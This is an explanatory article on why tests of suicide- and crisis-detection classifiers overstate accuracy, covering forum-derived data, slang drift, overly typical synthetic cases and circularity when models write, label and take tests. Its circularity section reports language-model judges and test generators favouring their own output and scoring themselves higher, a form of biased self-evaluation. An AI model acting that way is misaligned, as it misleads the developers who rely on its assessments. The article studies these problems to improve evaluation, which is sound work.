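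These labels are much better evidence of what clinicians consider a crisis than the intent behind a message generated by a language model. The best single models gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of the posts. The other 18% are not necessarily missed crises, because a model that confuses a passive wish to die with an active plan has still detected the danger.

The mix of posts differs greatly from chatbot traffic, though. Only 186 of the 600 posts (31%) had no crisis label, and those came from the same forums or from others about depression, loneliness and mental health. The test can show how well a model separates a crisis from ordinary unhappiness, but not how often it would flag a harmless question about killing a frozen computer program. Byun and colleagues also labelled only the writer's own experiences, so a post about a friend whose husband choked her has no crisis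 label, even though a company might well want its classifier to flag it.

*Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), draws on a wider range of text. The researchers chose 2,252 messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets to cover six kinds of crisis, including two that CRADLE Bench leaves out, panic attacks and risky behaviour. Covering every category is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the frequencies in the set reflect the researchers' choices.

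Even a random sample of forum posts would differ from chatbot messages, because a forum post has to make sense to strangers, so the writer usually gives the background and the problem in one text. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), suicidal posts averaged 851 characters, and the labelling rules required an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. A chatbot user can write one line, wait for a reply and add another. OpenAI says that signs of risk in its chats can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, and *Beyond Simulations* describes similarly indirect language that develops over time.

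Forum rules also affect what people post. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) reviewed the posting histories of 150 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, Reddit's main forum about suicidal thoughts. For 84% of them, the first post there explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis. The forum encourages such posts, while moderators of other mental-health forums remove them. Explicit messages are therefore unusually common in a dataset from r/SuicideWatch and unusually rare in one from a depression forum.

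People writing to a chatbot have no moderators or other members to write for, as they would on a forum. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations donated by 766 people who also answered a depression questionnaire. Among people with at least moderate symptoms, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health. These people used more first-person pronouns and absolute words than the others, as earlier research on social media would predict, but the differences were small. The best attempt to identify them from language alone had an AUC of 0.591, not far above chance. Identifying depression across someone's history is a different task from spotting a suicidal message, so this result is little direct evidence about crisis classifiers. It does suggest that most of what a distressed person types into a chatbot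 looks ordinary.

There is less evidence on whether people's style changes when they write to a machine. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customer-service messages to human agents with messages to chatbots. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups did not differ significantly in clarity, detail or emotion. Adding messages rewritten in a wider range of styles to the training data improved a model's accuracy on chatbot messages by only 2.9%. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that people adapt to a chatbot's style during a conversation about as much as they would to another person's. So a classifier trained on complete, explicit posts is probably more likely to fail because a chat message leaves out facts the classifier relies on than because the message has rougher grammar or lacks pleasantries.

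### Slang and the age of a test

People keep changing how they write after a test set is finished. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* uses posts from the last three months of 2022. A term for suicide that users coined later doesn't appear in such a set, so reweighting the examples can't correct for its absence. Similarly, a test run before "unalive" came into use could not have shown whether a classifier would catch the word.

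Existing words can change meaning too. If teenagers start using a phrase about dying to say that something is funny, the correct label for most messages containing it changes from dangerous to harmless. A classifier that labeled the phrase correctly in testing would then raise false alarms. But some people will still mean the phrase literally, and the classifier would need the rest of the conversation to tell the difference.

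A classifier built on a recent language model probably recognizes slang that was common when the model was trained, and may infer the meaning of a new term from context. It is unclear how much sensitivity such a classifier loses each year. Developers can estimate the loss by applying Fomin's method to time. They would train the classifier on messages up to a certain date, test it on later ones, and compare the result with that from a random split. This requires dated messages from real users, because a language model cannot reliably predict next year's slang.

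## Why written and generated cases are too typical

Prototypicality bias is the tendency of written and generated cases to resemble the textbook example of their category. Someone asked to write a suicidal message for a test will probably mention suicide, just as most people asked to name a bird will say robin or sparrow before penguin. This bias usually makes a classifier look better than it is, because textbook examples are the easiest to recognise.

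### Why the first example is an easy one

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch reviewed the evidence on prototypes in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). A prototype is a clear case of a category, which researchers identify by asking people how good an example it is. In one experiment, people learned artificial categories and then listed their members, naming the most prototypical ones first and most often. The researchers had controlled how often people saw each member, so familiarity alone does not explain the result.

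A category's prototypes, the examples that come to mind first, share many features with its other members and few with neighbouring categories, so they are hard to mistake for anything else. "I want to kill myself", for example, has little in common with any harmless message. A less typical message, such as "I've found someone to take the cat", could come from someone preparing to die or someone moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets.

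People also agree strongly on which cases are good examples of a category, even when they disagree about where the category ends. This may be why two clinicians labelled Verily's mostly explicit messages almost identically, while three GPs disagreed so much about which symptom-checker vignettes were urgent.

Rosch did not study people who write test cases. A clinician with a week to write fifty messages can deliberately look for unusual ones, so the bias should be weaker than in a quick listing task. But the clinician will still miss phrases they have never come across.

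### The spectrum effect in medical tests

Medical tests have the same problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can get falsely high scores if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some cancers release into the blood. Doctors were optimistic about it at first and disappointed later. Researchers now call it the spectrum effect when a test's measured sensitivity or specificity changes with the mix of patients.

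*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this effect arises. Many diseases range from barely present to severe, and a test's errors fall mainly on people close to the cut-off between ill and healthy. A pregnancy test would do very well at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either clearly pregnant or there with a friend, but less well in a population that includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy. False alarms often come from conditions that resemble the target. For example, one blood marker for heart failure also rises in kidney failure, and a study that compared patients with heart failure to healthy volunteers would not reveal those false alarms.

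In one hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in the study, but 72% and 92% in the general population. A family doctor who relied on the study would expect 78% of positive results to be correct, when only 50% would be. Both percentages are calculated with the right prevalence, 10%, so correcting a test score for prevalence is not enough if the mix of cases has changed too.

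Studies of real medical tests have a similar problem when they recruit patients and controls separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the typical groups in these studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It reports that Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that this design overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds among healthy people. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, tripling its odds ratio from 16 to 48 would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

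A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the inflation at almost fivefold for studies of severe cases and healthy controls. Only five studies used that design, though, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was also severe for a blood test for infection but much smaller for an alcohol questionnaire, so neither average can be used to correct results for a safety classifier.

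### From 95% to 70% with the same classifier

The figures in this table are invented, but the test mix is close to that of Verily's simulated messages, which were mostly explicit. A coded statement replaces a word such as "suicide" with, for example, a slang term or an emoji.

| Kind of dangerous message | Share the classifier catches | Share of the test | Share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
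| Explicit | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| Indirect | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Coded | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 95% | 70% |

The test's sensitivity is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. In real traffic it is 0.4 × 99% + 0.45 × 60% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 70%. The classifier therefore misses about six times as many dangerous messages as the test result implied, although it handles each kind of message as well as it did in the test. If the developer knew the real proportions of explicit and indirect messages and reweighted the test, the estimate would fall to 78%, which is still too high because the test has no coded messages.

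The same thing happens with harmless messages. A classifier may correctly ignore almost every question about appointments or insurance but wrongly flag many messages from people quoting a song, grieving for someone who died by suicide, or asking how much paracetamol is safe for a headache. If the test consists mostly of appointment questions, the measured specificity will be very high, but a service whose users often write about grief or medicines will get far more false alarms than the developer expects. This may partly explain why Verily's filter raised so many more false alarms on the second dataset than on the simulated messages.

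### Why language models tend towards typical text

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from its training text. Developers often set the model to favour the likelier choices. If most descriptions of suicidal thoughts in the training text are explicit, most of the generated ones will be too.

Preference training can strengthen this tendency. In this stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically favour familiar text, a preference they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the finding as a tendency for raters to prefer the answer that an untuned model would be more likely to write, even when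 both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias, because it is systematic.

A short calculation shows how a mild preference can squeeze out rare wording. In a standard form of preference training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

p · exp(r/β)

where p is its old probability, r is its reward, and β controls how closely the model stays to its old behaviour. Suppose that three phrasings are equally good, but raters give a bonus of α · log p for familiarity. The new probability is then proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and old probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

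Research on the loss of variety mostly supports this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who found that ordinary training on example answers preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, drew answers that all had the same meaning. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because many factual questions have only one good answer. Training on example answers can also make a model repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing stories about lighthouses and people called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

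Generated people can also become stereotypes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes how models reduce the variety within a social group to a few features that people associate with it. *VERA-MH* warns that simulated users may do the same, especially when a profile combines several identities. For example, a classifier could pass a test in which elderly widowers all describe their loneliness in the same way, but miss a real widower who only makes jokes.

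Generated text can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models, on some datasets, produced text that was more varied than the human text they were meant to match. A developer has to compare the generated cases with real ones to find out whether they vary too little or too much.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, one version of the method covered 87% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions, compared with 93% for the plain request. Either request takes little effort and is worth trying, but the probabilities a model generates don't measure how often real users write a given text.

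### Generated conversations beside real ones

Direct comparisons with real conversations come mostly from counselling, and they suggest that generated clients reveal too much too soon. In *CounselTraj* (2026), clients in synthetic datasets tended to give substantial information at the start, whereas people in real counselling opened up gradually. One dataset, PsyDial-D4, suggests that the difference comes from the model-written client messages. Its counsellors' messages are real, but a language model rewrote the clients' messages for privacy, and these clients followed a pattern similar to the fully synthetic ones. Early disclosure makes a classifier's task easier because clear evidence of danger appears early in the conversation.

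Turns in generated conversations also vary too little in length. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) compared real and generated sessions of a trauma therapy. The speakers took turns at similar rates, but the average generated turn was about a sixth as long as the average real turn. The standard deviation of turn length was 8% of the average in the generated sessions and 49% in the real ones.

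*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, across ten datasets, using a language model to label the emotion in each message. In ESConv, a set of 1,300 real chats with trained peer supporters, the most common label for help-seekers' messages was "neutral" (17%), followed by gratitude. In the synthetic sets, the most common labels were self-doubt, fear and anxiety, and "neutral" was not among the top five. A classifier tested on these synthetic patients is therefore tested on few of the ordinary remarks that surround a disclosure in a real chat.

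The synthetic sets did not all differ from ESConv in the same direction, as these four examples show. The rate of change is how often the patient's sentiment shifts from one message to the next.

| Dataset | Rate of sentiment change | Conversations with no change | Conversations ending positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (real) | 0.39 | 0.8% | 67% |
| SimPsyDial | 0.33 | 1.5% | 84% |
| PsychEval | 0.51 | 0.0% | 48% |
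| Gong's basic two-model set | 0.06 | 56.9% | 7% |

The prompts explain some of this. PsychEval's instructions asked for resistance and changing emotions, and its patients' emotions changed more often than real people's did. But distress followed less varied paths over a conversation in every synthetic set than in ESConv. Generating more conversations with the same method may add different words without adding different paths. When Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for more varied paths, the most common path fell from 42% to 36% of conversations, compared with 30% in ESConv. Asking for patients whose feelings responded to what the counsellor had just said made almost no difference, and newer models did little better.

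ESConv is only one collection, and the people in it were not in therapy, so some of the differences may come from the setting. The emotion labels are also uncertain, since three language models agreed only moderately on them (kappa of 0.62 to 0.68).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, transcribed 76 cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from public video sites and scored the words for emotion. They report that real sessions varied more emotionally than generated ones. Emotional intensity clearly did vary more across whole conversations and for counsellors, but the result was less clear for clients, whose words matter most to a classifier. For them, the difference in intensity was significant in only six of ten comparisons, and generated clients tended to vary slightly more in how positive or negative they were. People who let a website publish their therapy may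 also be unusually composed.

Averages can hide differences between synthetic and real conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* found that the two were broadly similar in average emotional tone and structure, and that the synthetic ones used a wider range of words for their length. But the synthetic conversations had more hedging and repetition, and emotions developed differently in them.

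### Measuring how lifelike simulated patients are

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) took more care than most to make simulated patients realistic. Their benchmark tests chatbots, but a developer could use the same kind of patient to test a classifier. They started from accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. They expanded these into 14,400 patient descriptions covering every combination of four risk categories, one of which was no risk, and three levels of mental clarity. The descriptions draw on 122 variables, including a patient's history, sources of support and style of disclosure. A program turned each description into instructions for GPT-4o, which played the patient for up to 20 turns and revealed the risk gradually.

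To check realism, the researchers compared the patients' words with 50 voice conversations between real users and Amanda, a mental-health chatbot. They cut both into pieces of about 20 words and used a language model to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that pieces with similar meanings are close together. They tried four models as the patient and calculated three measures. A lower figure on each measure means a closer match.

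| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.404–0.486 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.017–0.024 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.056–0.076 |

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the synthetic patients are realistic. How close these figures are is hard to judge because the paper does not give the distance between one group of real users and another. More importantly, the original studies had excluded users who presented with risk, so the researchers compared the real conversations only with simulated patients who were not at risk. The results are some evidence that GPT-4o can imitate a person talking about everyday distress, but no direct evidence about how it imitates a suicidal person.

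The mix of cases is also far from typical traffic. Of the 160 patients at risk in the public test, 89 were in imminent danger, 56 were at high risk and only 15 were at low risk. More than a fifth had all four risks. The 125 chatbot set-ups averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which covers recognising the risk, so this part of the test could show little difference between them. Severity alone doesn't explain the high scores, because overall scores were about the same for low and imminent risk. But a chatbot could question these patients for 20 turns, while a classifier may have to decide after one message.

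### Why a good average match can miss rare wording

Suppose that 2% of pieces of real text use coded language that the simulated patients never produce, and that the nearest simulated piece is 0.8 away for these and 0.4 away for all the others. The average distance would be 0.408 instead of 0.4. That increase is a tenth of the difference between the best and worst of the four models above, which the researchers considered similar. Yet coded messages account for 12 of the 30 percentage points of missed danger in the worked example.

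A small set of real conversations may not contain the rare wording. An expression that appears in one conversation in 200 has a 78% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50. Cutting text into 20-word pieces also discards the order of events, so a patient who reveals everything at once could match as closely as one who reveals it gradually.

Having a clinician read the real messages that are furthest from any synthetic one would be more informative. Comparing both variety and averages would also help. *PSI-Bench* (2026) does this for simulated patients with depression, comparing single turns, whole conversations and the diversity of the group. But its human conversations include acted and crowd-sourced ones, and people who act out depression may also give a typical version of it.

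### What testers can do about it

Starting from real text helps most when the tester keeps the original wording. SimPsyDial, built from real posts by people seeking help, covered the different paths of distress better than several other synthetic sets. But its patients still recovered too often, and the rewritten clients in PsyDial-D4 disclosed too early. In both sets, a model wrote the words for situations that came from real people. A tester who changes only the identifying details would keep more of what makes the message difficult. Training a generator on real messages can also bring the variety of its output closer to theirs, but a developer with enough messages to do this could test the classifier on some of them directly.

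Testers can also write each situation several times, from an open statement of intent to a remark that only hints at it, and report sensitivity at each level. These results would fill the first column in the worked example, and a buyer could combine them with their own estimate of the mix of levels. Danger and openness need separate scales, because a person with a plan and the means to carry it out may say very little. But labels become less certain when severity has several levels. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk only 66% of the time, and most disagreements over severity were between neighbouring levels.

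Deliberate near misses do the same for false alarms. A tester can change a dangerous message just enough to make it harmless, for instance by adding to the cat message that the new flat doesn't allow pets. If the classifier flags both versions, it is probably reacting to the shared words and ignoring the explanation. The score on these cases should be reported separately from overall specificity, because the tester chose how many to include.

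People who have been suicidal may know expressions that clinicians have never heard, and they can remember what they chose not to say. Vowels and colleagues used such people's accounts and included people with lived experience on the panel that developed the benchmark. However, GPT-4o still wrote the patients' messages, and the researchers did not compare the resulting cases with ones that clinicians had invented, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Writers with lived experience are also likely to recall the clearest moments of their own crises first. A larger and more varied group of writers would cover more ways of speaking, but some users write in a private code of symbols that nobody else would think to test.

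## Circularity when models write, label and take the test

Typical cases make a test easier for every classifier. A test can also be too easy for one classifier because that classifier, or a related model, wrote or labelled the cases. Researchers call this dependence "circularity".

### Where a model can enter twice

To build a synthetic test, a generator usually writes messages meant to be dangerous or harmless, a labeller assigns the reference labels, and a filter removes doubtful cases. The developer then trains the classifier on some of the remaining cases and scores it on the rest. One language model can write, label and filter the cases and also serve as the classifier, or the classifier can be a smaller model trained on that model's output. *Fence* (2026), for example, describes small safety classifiers whose training and validation sets are both synthetic.

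This can go wrong in four ways:

- The same generator makes the training and test cases, so the classifier has already learned the generator's habits.
- The same model labels the test and takes it.
- The labeller and the classifier are different models but make the same mistakes.
- The filter discards cases on which models disagree, which tend to be the hard ones.

### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

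Suppose an LLM judge and a classifier each give the right yes-or-no label for 90% of messages. The developer has only the judge's labels, so the classifier's score is the share of messages on which the two agree.

| | Errors independent | Half of errors shared | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Only the judge right | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Only the classifier right | 9% | 5% | 0% |
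| Both wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Measured accuracy | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is equally good in every column. With only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the test counts every shared mistake as a success. The classifier can therefore score 100% when both models mislabel the same 10% of messages. If those are coded suicidal messages that both models label harmless, the test reports no misses. The middle column gives the right accuracy only by coincidence, because the classifier gains as much from shared mistakes as it loses when only the judge is wrong.

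Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have a 10% error rate, the probability that they are both wrong on the same case is 1% plus 9% times ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Measured accuracy is then 82% plus 18% times ρ. Nobody can calculate ρ from the two models' answers alone, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

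### When training and test cases have the same source

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a safety classifier separately on each of three public datasets and tested each version on all three. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
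|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

In each column, the version trained on the same source as the test did best, by about 6 points on the first two datasets and 13 on ToxicChat. Some of this advantage may come from learning each dataset's definition of harm. But each dataset contains text from many writers, and text from a single generator probably has more consistent patterns for a classifier to learn.

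A classifier can also benefit when the judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained small student models on the answers. The same three models then judged which of two students had answered a new question better. The researchers measured bias as the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If a student won 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the average would be 50% and the bias 24%. The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

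| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it doesn't affect every pair. It is also hard to notice. The judges were barely better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9.0% in one comparison. A yes-or-no safety label leaves less room for stylistic preference than a choice between two long answers, and the bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The effect on a crisis classifier may therefore be smaller, except on borderline messages.

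### When a model takes a test it wrote

The clearest recent evidence comes from *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models judge conversations. A generator model writes two conversations and plants a flaw in one, which also determines the right answer. The judge has to pick the better conversation and identify the flaw. When GPT-5.5 was the generator, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus generated a new set the same way, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The exact ranks are uncertain because the new set had only 107 informative pairs, but a developer who used only one generator could not have seen that both models ranked higher on the cases they wrote themselves.

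Averages can hide this effect. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, while two other models did almost 20 points worse on their own family's tasks. Differences in difficulty can also produce such gaps. *PADMÉ* (2026) found that one model was 9.1 points more accurate on its own material than on other material, while two others were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate. It attributes most of this to how hard the material was. Tang's design avoids this problem because all the judges see the same conversations.

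Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, investigated where the advantage comes from. Seven language models each wrote a test in mathematics and one in language understanding, and then all seven took every test. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's standing on its own test with its standing on a human-made one. The advantage averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language, where 1 is the average model's score. They then measured three possible causes separately:

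| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in language |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own wrong labels | 67% | 80% |
| It asks about subjects it is good at | 18% | 11% |
| It finds its own wording easier | 15% | 9% |

Wrong labels account for the largest share of the advantage because a model that mislabels a question tends to make the same mistake when it answers. The shares are approximate, since the three effects add up to more than the total advantage and part of the measurement used another language model in place of human annotators. But they suggest that replacing a generator's labels would help more than rewriting its messages.

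Large language models may also favour data they have generated. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both large models, did better on their own conversations. However, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Maheshwari and colleagues, which found that small models favoured data they had generated and large ones did not.

Judges that grade free text, such as a classifier's explanation for a flag, can have a related bias towards their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed little bias either way. The bias can be large enough to change a ranking. In *K-Bench: measuring model performance on real scientific agent requests* (2026), which is unrelated to the mental-health benchmark of the same name, one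 judge overrated itself by about twice the gap between first and second place. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which the judge's answers are better, which again requires labels from outside.

### The labeller sets the ceiling

Search-engine researchers have debated machine labelling for years, because they need to know which documents are relevant to a query and human labels are expensive. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can score higher than the source of the answer key. The source agrees perfectly with its own key, and a system that disagrees with the key loses marks even when the system is right. With the 90% judge from the example above, a perfect classifier would score 90% and an exact copy of the judge would score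 100%, so a developer who trusted the test would choose the copy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern on a public leaderboard. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, the test overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

Soboroff acknowledges that human labels set a ceiling too, but the standard is then human judgement. He also allows an exception when the labeller has information the system lacks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) makes a similar point, and adds that the labeller may be too expensive to use as the system itself. Both conditions can hold for a safety classifier. For example, a small classifier might be given only a user's first message, while a large model labels that message using the whole conversation, including a later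 admission that the user has a plan. The extra context would help with vague messages, but less with a code that neither model can interpret.

The main defence of machine labels is that they often put systems in the right order even when the scores are wrong. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) compared two rankings of 75 systems entered in a search competition, one based on human labels and the other on labels from a language-model tool called Umbrela. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the best 20 systems, however, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in 24% of pairs. People had labelled results for only 27 queries, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

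Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used Umbrela to reorder its results. When scored with human labels, the results improved, so Umbrela was useful as a component, but it no longer worked as a measure. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

*NewTerm* (2024) gives more favourable evidence from a test of whether language models know new words. People agreed with the automatically generated answers in 82% of cases, and filtering the test by hand changed the models' accuracy by an average of 1.59 points without changing their order. A machine-labelled test can therefore be reasonable for comparing classifiers that differ a lot in quality, as long as none is related to the labeller. It is much weaker evidence of how many dangerous messages a classifier misses. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues,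 2025) cites work on dialogue systems in which two methods ranked the systems identically, although their agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using a judge from another company reduces these problems less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same factual claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

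Their formula explains why, because its first term, p₁p₂, doesn't depend on the correlation. Two inaccurate models will therefore often be wrong together even if their errors are independent. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a developer would do better to look for an accurate judge than just an unrelated one. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false. The models answered without reasoning first, and a judge that reasons may do better.

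Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1) · average correlation]

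which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, when fewer than one question in the whole set would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous questions, so the figures may be better on clear ones.

Stronger models may share more errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions,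 while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

None of these experiments used messages from people in crisis. Still, language models are trained on much of the same public text, so several of them could easily misinterpret the same phrase if it is rare in that text.

### Discarding the cases that models dispute

Developers often use agreement between models to clean their data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes such a filter for a safety classifier's training data. Several language models label each message, and the developers drop any message without a majority label. They also drop messages originally labelled "unsafe" that the models don't recognise as unsafe. This second rule would remove the coded messages that the models can't decode.

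Filtering a test this way raises the score without changing the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the 800 plain dangerous messages in a test and 60% of the 200 indirect ones. Its sensitivity is 912 out of 1,000, or 91%. If the filter keeps all the plain messages but only 40 of the indirect ones, sensitivity becomes 816 out of 840, or 97%. The real rise would probably be larger, because the 40 indirect messages that models agreed on are likely to be easier than the rest.

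Models often disagree about a case because its label is wrong, which is a good reason to filter. Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of their remaining pairs after a human audit found unreliable labels among them. But filters also change the mix of cases. Of 1,200 pairs that Tang's generator produced, 652 passed all the checks. The checks kept 82% of the pairs with a needless refusal but only 17% of those with a badly organised answer.

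Checking labels after filtering doesn't measure their quality on the samples the filter removed. *MUCH* (2025), a test for detecting false claims, keeps only samples on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agree about every claim. Two people then labelled 200 of the remaining samples and agreed closely with the models (kappas of 0.82 and 0.85). This is good evidence about the labels on the remaining samples, but not about how well the models label difficult ones.

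Some developers do the opposite and discard the cases on which models agree. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) removed 70% to 85% of its generated questions because every model chose the same answer. This makes a test harder, but it also removes questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a model used to filter out easy cases usually drops in the ranking on the resulting test.

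A better approach is to send disputed cases to people. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled existing safety datasets and had people settle the difficult cases. The developer can then report the classifier's score on disputed cases separately. If clinicians can't agree either, the developer should mark the case as ambiguous instead of deleting it.

### What each remedy removes

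Using a generator or judge from another model family removes most of the advantage a classifier gets from familiar style. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation and keeping it out of the system under test, but warn that some bias may remain because models' training data overlap. Mixing several generators also helps. When Yuan and colleagues combined tests from several models and had the models correct one another's labels and wording, the correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Neither approach removes mistakes that all the models share.

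Human labels address those mistakes directly if the labellers don't see the intended answer. Soboroff warns that people trust a computer's suggestion more than they should, and Dietz and colleagues describe reviewers who simply approve a model's labels. In Tang's study, the model that checked each pair was told the intended answer, which makes checking easier but also makes it easier to accept a flaw that nobody else would notice. A clinician who reads "I've found someone to take the cat" with the label "suicidal" next to it may see danger that the words alone don't convey. Blind labels would catch this, but the messages would still have the generator's typical wording.

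A developer can also have the cases written before anyone writes the classifier's policy, the instructions that define what it should flag. This prevents the writer from borrowing the policy's categories and phrases, which the classifier would recognise, and may reveal kinds of danger that the policy leaves out. The experiments above didn't test this remedy. The cases also stop being independent once the developer revises the policy to fix the errors they expose, and the writer and the policy's author may have the same idea of what a suicidal person sounds like.

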